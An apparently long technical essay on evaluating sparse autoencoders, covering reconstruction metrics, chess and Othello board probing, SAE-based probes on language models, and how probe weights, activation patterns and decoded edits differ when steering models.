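The chess SAEs' reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original activations. Squaring this gives 0.94, so a reconstruction with that similarity misses about 6% of the activation's squared length, even when rescaled to fit best. If the positions of the pieces account for a tenth of that squared length, in directions of their own, the SAE could omit more than half of the board information and still score 0.97. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that squared error assigns an SAE's capacity by distance in activation space and doesn't measure whether a given target remains predictable. Omitting a fact that the model encodes with a short vector adds little to the squared error, however much the model relies on that fact.

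Researchers often quote a second measure, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H_SAE is its loss with x̂ in place of x, and H_0 is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing left the chess model guessing evenly among its 72 tokens, for example, its loss would be 4.28, and the rise from 0.94 to 1.19 that Davis and colleagues measured would count as 93% of the loss recovered. Yet that rise lowers the probability of the correct token by about 22% (as a geometric average). The measure also gives little weight to facts that rarely affect the next move, such as the square of an undeveloped rook.

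Karvonen and colleagues found a difference in SAE quality that the usual scores didn't show. Their SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on loss recovered at a given L0, but the larger ones did better on direct measures of how well the latents matched the board.

Even a perfect reconstruction leaves the choice of latents open. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which every activation is a multiple of one unit vector v. Take a second direction u at right angles to v and use the decoder directions

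d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Adding equal amounts of d₊ and d₋ cancels their components along u and leaves only a multiple of v. Two more latents with the opposite directions handle negative multiples. This works for any angle θ strictly between 0° and 90°, and for any other direction in place of u. Infinitely many SAEs therefore have zero error, and two of them can have almost no overlap between their decoder directions. By the earlier argument, the latents of all these SAEs give a perfect linear readout. The readout therefore shows that the information survived, but not that the SAE found the model's own units.

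### What the reconstruction error contains

If the board is missing from the reconstruction, a linear probe should be able to find it in the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what SAEs leave out in three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error vector e on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained more, between 70% and 95% of the variance.

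Random noise would not be predictable in this way. If an SAE left some subspace of the residual stream out of its reconstruction, the error would be the part of x in that subspace, which is a linear function of x. The researchers infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the map only corrects reconstructions that are too short, because the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as x, and its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5.

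The linear share of the error was larger for SAEs with fewer latents and a lower L0. The chess SAEs also have a low L0, about 14, but percentages from language models may not apply to chess. In the middle layers, when SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor the linear map explained stayed about the same size. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

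To see whether the two parts of the error differed in kind, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are small, but they suggest that the linear part contains more features that a better dictionary could learn. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither should be treated as harmless.

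They also kept an SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents at the same L0. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%. With the dictionary and sparsity fixed, choosing better latents for each input therefore recovers little of the unexplained variance.

An SAE's training data also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B and finds that the clinical SAEs leave a smaller error with less linear structure. The gap in chess, however, more likely comes from low L0. Overly broad training data can't explain it, because Davis and colleagues trained their SAEs only on chess games.

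### Two ways to score a dictionary against a board

The clearest evidence that an SAE can retain most of a board comes from 2024 work by Karvonen and colleagues. They trained over 500 SAEs on layer 6 of each of two models, one for Othello and one for chess, and scored them in two ways. Both scores use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the property holds). F1 is low if either is low.

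Coverage measures how well the best single latent matches each property. For a property such as "knight on f3", the researchers treat each latent as a detector that turns on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and take the highest F1 score among the latents. Coverage is the average of these scores over all properties.

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together recover the board, and it requires no trained probe. On 1,000 games, the researchers label each latent with every property it predicts with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they count a property as present if any latent with that label fires, then compute F1 for the resulting board.

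| Readout | Chess coverage | Chess board reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

High reconstruction with low coverage means the latents carry the facts, but each fact is spread over many latents. Suppose ten latents each fire in a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never without one. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18. Together they detect the knight every time, for an F1 of 1. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents of this sort, which respond to a configuration such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. They lower coverage, but a linear probe can add them up.

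Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. For whether the player to move can give check, the best coverage was 0.54 and the best reconstruction was 0.27, compared with 0.93 for a linear probe. One latent tracked the property moderately well, but few reached the 95% precision that the reconstruction rule requires. A low reconstruction score can therefore result from this rule rather than from the latents, so it can't replace a trained probe.

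The chess figure of 0.85 is less certain than it looks, because an appendix to the same paper lists 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage of the board state. Either figure still suggests that chess SAEs can retain far more of the board than those of Davis and colleagues seem to. The scores aren't directly comparable, since Karvonen and colleagues ignored empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. They had good reason to, because an SAE on the first layer, where the model has hardly any information about the board, scored 0.52 with the starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Other reports of chess probe accuracy should leave them out too, or at least give the accuracy with and without them.

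### Othello results before and after

An earlier result on Othello sounds much worse. In a 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite, Robert Huben and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board features. They counted a feature as found only if a single latent separated positions with and without it at an AUROC above 0.9, where AUROC is the probability that the latent is more active on a random position with the feature than on a random one without it. All nine latents detected empty squares, which can be read linearly from the list of moves. The count rose to 33 with separate encoder and decoder weights and other layers.

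This criterion is stricter than board reconstruction because it gives no credit to latents that work only in combination. It is also stricter than coverage because it gives no credit for near misses, whereas a latent with an F1 of 0.5 still adds 0.5 to coverage before averaging. One latent in the report fired when all the squares from F2 to F6 held white discs. It contains information about five squares but is a poor detector for any one of them. The count of nine is therefore compatible with an SAE that retains most of the board, but not with one that has a separate latent for each board fact. The model was also weaker than the usual Othello model, with 5% of its predicted moves illegal, and the SAE had only 1,024 latents.

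Cao and colleagues, who applied the board-game scores to eight types of SAE in 2026, point out that the Othello coverage score divides by 192 properties, although the 64 for empty squares can't contribute. The highest possible score is therefore 0.667. They left their own figures uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 ones, which implies that the published 0.52 has the same maximum. If so, the corrected score is 0.52/0.667, or 0.78, and single latents match Othello discs considerably better than the original comparison with 0.99 suggests.

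Cao and colleagues also chose one SAE of each type with an L0 near 219, about 15 times that of the chess SAEs. These SAEs' board reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. So a high L0 doesn't guarantee that the board can be read from an SAE's latents, and the type of SAE matters too. Five of the eight SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues, so the high end of the range is a partial check on the 2024 result, not an independent replication.

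The SAE may also not be responsible for these scores. In their post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen and colleagues added a baseline that uses the model's own MLP activations with no SAE. It reached surprisingly good coverage on Othello, which suggests that some single neurons already track board facts. Coverage should count in a dictionary's favour only if it exceeds this baseline.

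*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares SAEs with linear probes on the Othello model and concludes that SAEs give more robust and disentangled insight into compositional features, while probes mainly find features useful for classification. This is consistent with the scores above, because an SAE may show how a model groups squares, which a probe for single squares can't, and still lose information that the probe can read. Zhang (2026) reports similar success in a thesis on a transformer trained in a well-controlled domain, where a single decision tree fully explained more than 70% of the dictionary's features. However, a latent that follows a clear rule about several facts can be readable without representing any one of those facts separately.

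### Probing language models through SAEs

Board games provide exact labels but cover only a few kinds of fact. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on language models. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

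The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the raw activations. To avoid choosing a method with hindsight, the researchers selected the one that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the available methods to see whether adding the probes improved the test AUROC.

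With plenty of balanced data it didn't. The validation step selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when labels were scarce or unreliable, since latents that match concepts should leave a probe with less to learn. They therefore tested four harder regimes:

| Regime | What the researchers changed | Outcome for SAE probes |
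|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered or translated, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

Covariate shift can show that a latent detects something narrower than its description suggests. A latent for mentions of living rooms tracked an English expression rather than the concept. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all.

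One success was on a grammar dataset, where a single latent was considerably better than logistic regression at classifying the sentences that the original annotators had apparently mislabelled. But ordinary probes could also reveal that the dataset contained such errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found that stronger baselines removed much of the SAE probes' other apparent advantage as well. SAE probes that could take each latent's maximum over the whole text beat baselines limited to the last token on 19.6% of the datasets tested, but only on 8.7% when the baseline could also draw on the whole text.

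These results measure how useful the latents are, and are weaker evidence about whether information is missing from them. A probe limited to 128 latents may fail because the fact is spread over 500, even if the full code retains it. The researchers found that probes improved with more latents and with higher-L0 SAEs, but newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

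Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the missing control in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these new jailbreaks. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the kinds in the training data, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

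Probes on the full reconstruction were also significantly worse on unfamiliar inputs than probes on the residual stream. The reconstruction includes the contribution of every active latent, so picking too few latents can't explain this result. The reconstruction error contained something that the ordinary probe relied on to generalise. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary ones. Checking only familiar examples could miss this kind of loss, so the probe on x̂ also needs testing on unfamiliar inputs, such as chess positions from openings that the training games don't contain.

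## Turning a readout into an edit

A probe on SAE latents can read a fact perfectly and still produce a bad edit. The probe's weights combine the parts of an activation into a score that ideally depends only on that fact, while an edit has to reproduce how the activation changes when the fact changes. The weight vector and the vector of that change are generally different, with or without an SAE.

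### Readout weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists, who train linear classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or small brain regions, met this problem first. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why a region with a large weight does not necessarily take part in the task. Weights that decode accurately are enough for a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

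One example has two channels and two conditions. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. Channel 2 averages zero in both, so it contains no information about the condition. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so a classifier can use channel 2 to cancel some of the noise in channel 1. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, which raises the correlation between its score and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Someone who wanted to turn one condition into the other should still change only channel 1.

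The classifier's vector w contains the readout weights, which give the score ŝ = w · x. The activation pattern a is the average change in each coordinate of x when the score rises by one. Haufe and colleagues convert one into the other with

a = Σ_x w / Var(ŝ)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the activations. The product Σ_x w is the covariance of each coordinate with the score, so a contains the slopes from regressing each coordinate on the score. For several facts at once, with one column of W for each, the formula becomes

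A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Here Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the scores, and multiplying by its inverse separates facts that tend to occur together. The readout weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true of brain recordings or residual streams.

The conversion is still in use. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights often fall on sources that have no relevant signal and only help cancel noise. However, the paper uses only the size of each pattern entry because correlations between sources can still affect the sign, and an edit needs both size and sign.

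### A worked example

Let s be the fact to edit and c some other fact, a confound, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't. Latent 1 fires for either of them, with activation s + c, and latent 2 fires for c alone. Their decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Leaving out the decoder's bias, the reconstruction is

x̂ = (s + c)(1, 0) + c(0.8, 0.6) = s(1, 0) + c(1.8, 0.6)

Turning s on adds (1, 0), so that is the correct edit.

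Latent 1 minus latent 2 equals s exactly, so the weights (1, −1) are a perfect readout. Passing them through the decoder gives

(1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6)

This vector equals 2(1, 0) − (1.8, 0.6), so adding it raises s by 2 and lowers c by 1. The edit removes c if it was present, but if c was absent, the edit sets it to −1, a value that never occurs when the model runs normally. A weaker edit has the same problem, because c still falls by half as much as s rises. The minus sign is right for reading, where it removes c's contribution to latent 1, but in the decoded edit it subtracts c from the model's represented state.

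The conversion formula fixes this. Suppose s and c are independent with the same variance v. Latent 1 then has variance 2v, latent 2 has variance v, and their covariance is v. Multiplying this covariance matrix by (1, −1) gives (v, 0), and dividing by the variance of s gives (1, 0). This is the pattern in terms of the latents, and it decodes to the correct edit.

A difference of means gives the same answer without a probe. If c holds in a fraction p of cases, the average latents are (1 + p, p) when s holds and (p, p) when it doesn't, so the difference is again (1, 0). The two methods agree because, for any true-or-false property, the covariance with the label divided by the label's variance equals the difference of means. Haufe and colleagues note that, for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the covariance with the label gives the pattern's direction even if the readout is imperfect.

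Both methods go wrong when s and c are correlated. Suppose c holds in 70% of the cases with s and 30% of those without it. The difference of mean latents is then (1.4, 0.4), which decodes to (1.72, 0.24). This edit adds 0.4 of c for each unit of s. Chess has many such correlations. A white bishop is much more likely to stand on c1 early in a game, so a difference of means for that bishop also includes some of the general difference between early and late positions.

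An ordinary probe trained on x̂ does no better than the decoded readout. Its perfect weights are (1, −3), because 1.8 − 3 × 0.6 = 0, which is five times (0.2, −0.6). So the difference between readout weights and patterns can explain why a decoded edit fails, but not why raw probe edits did so much better in chess.

### When the dictionary should help

Now suppose latent 1 fires for s alone and everything else stays the same. The reconstruction becomes s(1, 0) + c(0.8, 0.6). The best readout from the latents uses only latent 1, with weights (1, 0), and decoding those weights gives the edit (1, 0), which is correct.

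The directions for s and c overlap, so the raw probe needs the weights (1, −4/3) to cancel c, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 4/3 = 0. Adding those weights to the activation raises s by 2.78 and lowers c by 2.22. The SAE-latent probe needs no cancelling weight because the encoder has already separated s from c. The decoded edit also stays at (1, 0) when s and c are correlated, unlike the difference of means. A good dictionary should therefore produce cleaner edits than either the raw probe or the difference of means.

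This advantage depends on latent 1 being a nearly perfect detector. If it misses some cases of s, a trained probe will also give weight to latents for facts that often accompany s, and decoding will write those facts into the model too.

Mixed latents don't always ruin a decoded edit. Suppose ten latents each combine a knight on f3 with a different companion piece, and each decoder direction is the sum of the knight's direction and the companion's. Suppose also that the knight and companion directions are all at right angles and of equal length. A probe that gives the ten latents equal weight then decodes to ten parts knight and one part of each companion, so the knight accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the squared length. The damage in the worked example came from the negative weight, which a probe needs when a latent also fires when the fact is false.

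Decoding a probe's weights can also cause problems when latents differ in strength. Suppose a fact activates latent A at strength 10 half the time and latent B at strength 0.1 the other half. A probe needs a weight of 0.1 on A and 10 on B to give the same score in both cases. Decoding those weights produces a vector made almost entirely of B's direction, although B contributes a hundredth as much as A to the real activations. The difference of mean latents keeps the correct proportions, with 5 for A and 0.05 for B. Multiplying the probe's weights by the latents' covariance matrix also restores these proportions.

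### Decoding a difference of means

The other SAE edit in the chess experiment, the decoded difference of mean latents, avoids readout weights altogether. However, it makes surprisingly little use of the dictionary. Let T be the positions where the fact holds and F those where it doesn't. Because the decoder is a matrix plus a constant,

W_dec (E[f | T] − E[f | F]) = E[x̂ | T] − E[x̂ | F]

Decoding the difference of mean latents gives exactly the difference of mean reconstructions. Each reconstruction is the activation minus the reconstruction error e, so the edit also equals

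(E[x | T] − E[x | F]) − (E[e | T] − E[e | F])

This is the ordinary difference of means on the residual stream, minus the difference in average error. How the SAE divides a reconstruction among its latents makes no difference, so an SAE with one latent for each piece on each square would produce the same edit as an SAE with mixed latents if their reconstructions were the same.

Davis and colleagues blame their SAE results on latents that combine unrelated pieces and squares. That could explain why the decoded probe weights failed, but by this identity it can't explain why the decoded difference of means failed. The second failure must come from the reconstruction error, the difference of means itself or the strength of the edit.

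The chess study therefore lacks the control that would isolate the SAE's contribution, which is to add the raw difference of means, computed from the same positions, at the same strengths. If the raw vector worked and the decoded one failed, the SAE would have lost or distorted the necessary direction. If both failed, the SAE would not be the cause. The cosine similarity between the two vectors can be measured before running any edit, and a value close to 1 would mean that the SAE had hardly changed the direction.

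The very sparse chess SAEs may preserve the broad difference between early and late positions but lose much of the detail about single pieces. Scaling the edit to a fixed length would then produce a vector that mostly changes the apparent stage of the game. The raw control would also test this guess. But the identity requires all the latents, so if an experimenter decodes only the few that differ most, the way the reconstruction is divided among latents matters again.

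### Predicting what an edit will do

Probe weights, patterns and differences of means all come from activations recorded while the model runs normally. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations do not, in general, determine how an edit will change the output.

A model's observed activations and outputs may not determine the effect of an edit. Suppose a model only ever produces the activations (0, 0) and (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1. The function F(x) = x₁ + t x₂ fits these observations for every value of t. Adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by t, which could be any number. No correlation, probe or difference of means computed from the observations can determine t. Guo and colleagues prove the same for any edit whose average lies even partly outside the span of the differences between observed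 activations. Their proof allows the model to be any function in a broad class of smooth functions, so further knowledge of the model could narrow the possibilities.

The theorem matters most for small samples. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues group prompts by task, answer and length, so each group has at most eleven test prompts. Those prompts span at most ten dimensions, and over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lies outside that span. Hundreds of thousands of chess positions probably span all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. An edit could still produce combinations that never occur in play, such as a board without a king.

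Anyone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient ∇F, which gives the change in output for a small step in any direction. If Δ(x) is the vector that an edit adds at activation x, its average first-order effect is

α = E[Δ(x) · ∇F(x)]

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. They compare it with the effect estimated from a probe. To get that estimate, they regress the model's output on a latent's score and multiply the slope by how far the edit moves that score. Although this probe predicts the model's output and an SAE-latent probe for chess predicts what is on a square, in both cases the researcher uses an association in the data to choose or judge an edit.

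The gap between the probe-implied effect and the attribution splits exactly into three terms, and Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Term | Source of the gap | Example | Probe | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output is curved, so the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope | x is −1 or 1, the output is x³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | The edit doesn't move everything that moves with the latent in the data | Two coordinates are always equal, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
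| Edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together | x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The omitted-variable term covers the mismatch between readout weights and activation patterns. The covariance term is zero when the edit adds the same vector every time, as steering does, but it can be large for an ablation, which removes however much of a latent is present.

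The probe is sometimes closer to the real effect than the gradient is. In the last example, setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 in one case and by −1 in the other, an average of −0.5, as the probe predicts. The gradient overstates the effect because the slope falls as x approaches 0.

In practice the gradient did much better. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers, using a public SAE at one layer of each model. They used a statistical measure of feature importance to pick latents on 7,063 prompts. On separate prompts, they set one latent at a time to zero at every token position except the first and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. The errors below are in standard deviations of that log-probability within a task.

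| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's predicted signs score worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the final token position, where many latents never fire, and it predicts no change for any latent that is inactive there.

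A better estimate comes from their comparison of probe slopes with attributions for steering at the final position. The two had opposite signs in 27 (19%) of the 141 pairs of latent and task for which both differed reliably from zero. The slopes exaggerated effects more consistently than they got the sign wrong. For the latents with the largest slopes, the slope was typically 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect, even after the researchers re-estimated the slope on fresh prompts. In a separate analysis of ablations, probes that averaged over all prompt positions rarely missed an edit entirely, but they also overstated the effects.

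The gradient predicts the effects of very small steps almost perfectly, as it should by definition, but it is less accurate for large ones. When the researchers moved activations by five times a latent's largest observed value, the prediction was off by more than half for 65% to 74% of the pairs in their main selection. A first-order prediction might also be poor for the chess edits, which reduce the probability of the model's most likely move from around 60% to nearly zero. The attribution covers only one chosen output, so an edit can have exactly the predicted effect on that output while altering several other facts.

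### Setting a whole board at once

In a board game, an experimenter can train probes for every fact and use them together. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new Othello model with the same design as the original and fitted linear probes at each layer. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer was often enough to flip a disc, but it could also have side effects. In one case, an edit meant for the disc on A1 also flipped B2, and the model then gave a low probability to the legal move B4. The probe directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, but Baldwin couldn't tell whether the model's own directions did too or whether the probe had picked up a correlation in the training data.

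To avoid this, Baldwin edited the whole board with the pseudo-inverse of the probe matrix. The matrix W has 192 rows, one for each of three states on 64 squares, and turns a 512-dimensional activation into readings z = Wx. Its pseudo-inverse W⁺ works in the opposite direction:

x_new = W⁺ z_target

If any activations give exactly the target readings, this formula finds the shortest of them. Baldwin set the target readings by hand after looking at typical log-probabilities for each state. The edit then replaced the model's entire residual stream after one layer with x_new, discarding everything the probes don't measure.

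The model still clearly separated the legal moves on the new board from the illegal ones. Across about 28,000 such edits, it put the least probability on illegal moves when the edit came after layer 4 or 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. After edits at earlier layers, the represented board mostly reverted to that of the real game. Edits at later layers removed calculations the model needed to choose moves.

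A pseudo-inverse also provides edits for single facts. If the probe's rows are linearly independent, adding a column of W⁺ changes one reading by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the worked example with a mixed latent, the probes for s and c are (1, −3) and (0, 5/3). The inverse of the matrix with these rows has columns (1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6), which are the correct edits for s and c. Unlike a difference of means, this works even when s and c are correlated.

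Only facts that have a probe get this protection. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the pseudo-inverse W⁺ gives the activation patterns only when there are as many facts as dimensions. The pseudo-inverse would also be less convenient in chess, where a probe with 13 classes for each square has 832 outputs and the stream has 768 dimensions. Forcing nearly all of those readings to chosen values could require abnormally large activations. A gentler method would add W⁺ times the desired change in the readings and leave the rest of the stream unchanged.

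Baldwin also found a fact that probes could read but raw probe directions couldn't properly edit. He trained another model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner and followed that preference 80% of the time. A probe identified the preferred corner with 99% accuracy, but adding the probe's direction never reversed the preference. The edit immediately disturbed the represented board, and later layers restored the board. Similar probes on the original model, whose training games had no such preference, reached 93%, so most of the accuracy could have come from the positions of the discs. The probe direction probably combined the preference with its visible consequences on the board.

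### Comparing the edits

We can compare these methods on equal terms using the worked example, in which c holds in 70% of the cases with s and 30% of those without. The table shows how much each edit changes c per unit increase in s.

| Edit | Change in c if latent 1 mixes s and c | Change in c if latent 1 fires for s alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe weights | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Decoded SAE-latent probe | −0.5 | 0 |
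| Difference of means, or pattern for s alone | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Pseudo-inverse, or joint pattern for s and c | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of an output that depends only on s | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The gradient and raw probe rows match because an output that depends only on s changes fastest along the readout weights for s. Following the gradient is therefore no cleaner than adding the probe weights, though Guo and colleagues' method is good for predicting the effect of a given edit. In a game, an edit along the gradient of a move's probability may also suppress the move without changing the represented board.

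For board games, the joint pattern looks like the best baseline. The experimenter regresses the activations on all the board labels at once, which separates correlated pieces as far as the data allow. This isn't fully possible in language models, where many confounds have no labels, but a difference of means can be more reliable there if it uses pairs of inputs that differ in only one fact. Unlike the other methods, the SAE-latent probe could separate s from c even if nobody had thought to label c, but only if the dictionary's latents don't mix the two.

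### Why raw probe weights worked in chess

In chess, raw probe weights closed about 81% of the gap between no edit and normal play, although by this comparison they should have been a poor choice. Davis and colleagues cite the warning that a probe good at reading a model's state may be useless for editing it. Their experiments don't establish why their probes were an exception, though there are some plausible reasons.

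One reason may be that all the chess edits had the same length. If later layers read a fact with weights r, an edit u changes their reading by r · u, which for a fixed length is largest when u points along r. Later layers have to separate the same overlapping directions as the probe, so they may well use similar weights. In the example with a mixed latent, an edit of length 1 along (1, −3) raises the reading of s by 3.16, while the correct edit (1, 0) raises it by 1. Comparing edits at equal length therefore favours probe weights over a difference of means. It would be fairer to scale the edits so that they all change the reading by the same amount.

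The legality score may also hide the cost. Lowering c in the example corresponds to disturbing another piece, which the score can miss.

Or the chess probe weights may have been close to the activation patterns. A penalty on large weights moves a probe in that direction. With least squares and a penalty λ, the weights are

w = (Σ_x + λI)⁻¹ Cov(x, s)

As λ grows, w becomes proportional to Cov(x, s), which points the same way as the difference of means. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Davis and colleagues trained their probes for fifteen epochs, and only a direct comparison of the vectors would show how close the probes came to the difference of means.

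The training data give a hint that the probe directions weren't finely tuned to particular confounds. Davis and colleagues trained the probes on the last five tokens of each game but made their edits between tokens 5 and 35. Pieces occur together differently in the opening and at the end of a game, so weights that relied heavily on cancelling end-of-game correlations should have transferred badly to the earlier tokens.

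To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could use Σ_x to convert the chess probe weights into a pattern, then edit with the weights, the pattern and the raw difference of means at several strengths, while reading the other 63 squares with separately trained probes. If the weights and the pattern are nearly parallel, the probes had in effect learned the right edit. If they differ, and the weights work with a shorter edit but disturb more squares, the raw probe scored well because of the fixed length and the lenient grading.

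## Choosing which latents to change

Editing with a decoded probe changes every latent to which the probe gives a weight. An experimenter could instead change only one latent or a handful. Researchers who work with language models usually do this and call it steering. They raise a latent's value while the model generates text, hoping to push the text towards some concept. The result depends on picking the right latent from a dictionary of tens of thousands.

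Researchers can choose a latent by what makes it fire or by what the model does when they change it. The first method takes less compute because one pass over a large body of text records the activations of all the latents. Most published labels come from showing a language model the passages where a latent fires most strongly and asking for a summary. But changing a latent that fires on a concept may do little to make the model express that concept.

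### Encoders read and decoders write

The dot product of a latent's encoder vector (its row of the encoder matrix) with the activation determines whether the latent fires, while an edit adds a multiple of its decoder direction. Training doesn't force these two vectors to be parallel. The encoder vector has to distinguish the latent's concept from others with overlapping directions, so it resembles readout weights, while the decoder direction resembles an activation pattern. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Haufe and colleagues on this point and treats the decoder directions, rather than the encoder vectors, as the SAE's representation of concepts.

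In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how far the encoder and decoder vectors differ in public SAEs. For Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarity averages about 0.8 but falls to about 0.55 in the early layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is well below the Gemma values throughout. Even at 0.8, 36% of the decoder vector's squared length is orthogonal to the encoder direction.

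A label based on what makes a latent fire could mislead even if the latent's encoder and decoder vectors were parallel, because the later layers determine what the added vector does. Suppose a latent fires on the word "primary", and adding its decoder vector makes later layers process the current word as "primary". The model should then predict whatever usually follows that word. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes such a latent in Gemma 2. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly.

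### Inferring a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng predict what a latent does from the weights alone. They compare e with the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens should make the latent fire. They also pass d through the model's final normalisation and its unembedding, the matrix that turns the last residual-stream vector into a score, or logit, for each token. This calculation, called the logit lens, gives the output tokens that the latent would promote if no later layer changed its effect.

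A latent counts as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group. The top ten must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of the top hundred must be concentrated on a few tokens. The cut-offs are the median values at one layer of each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers promote a coherent group of output tokens, but over half of those in the last layer do. Coherent groups of input tokens become rarer in later layers and nearly disappear after the first third of the model. The Gemma models don't show this separation, since they use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. About a quarter of their latents meet the criteria, with higher shares in the first and last layers than in the middle.

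To check the predictions about output, the researchers set semantic latents to zero, one at a time, on prompts where they fired strongly. Depending on the model and layer, the logit of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1. Removing a non-semantic latent with a decoder direction of similar length changed the same logit by at most 0.13. Measuring this token favours the semantic latents, but removing them also changed the whole output distribution far more. These tests do not check the predictions from the encoder, because setting a latent to zero removes only what it writes.

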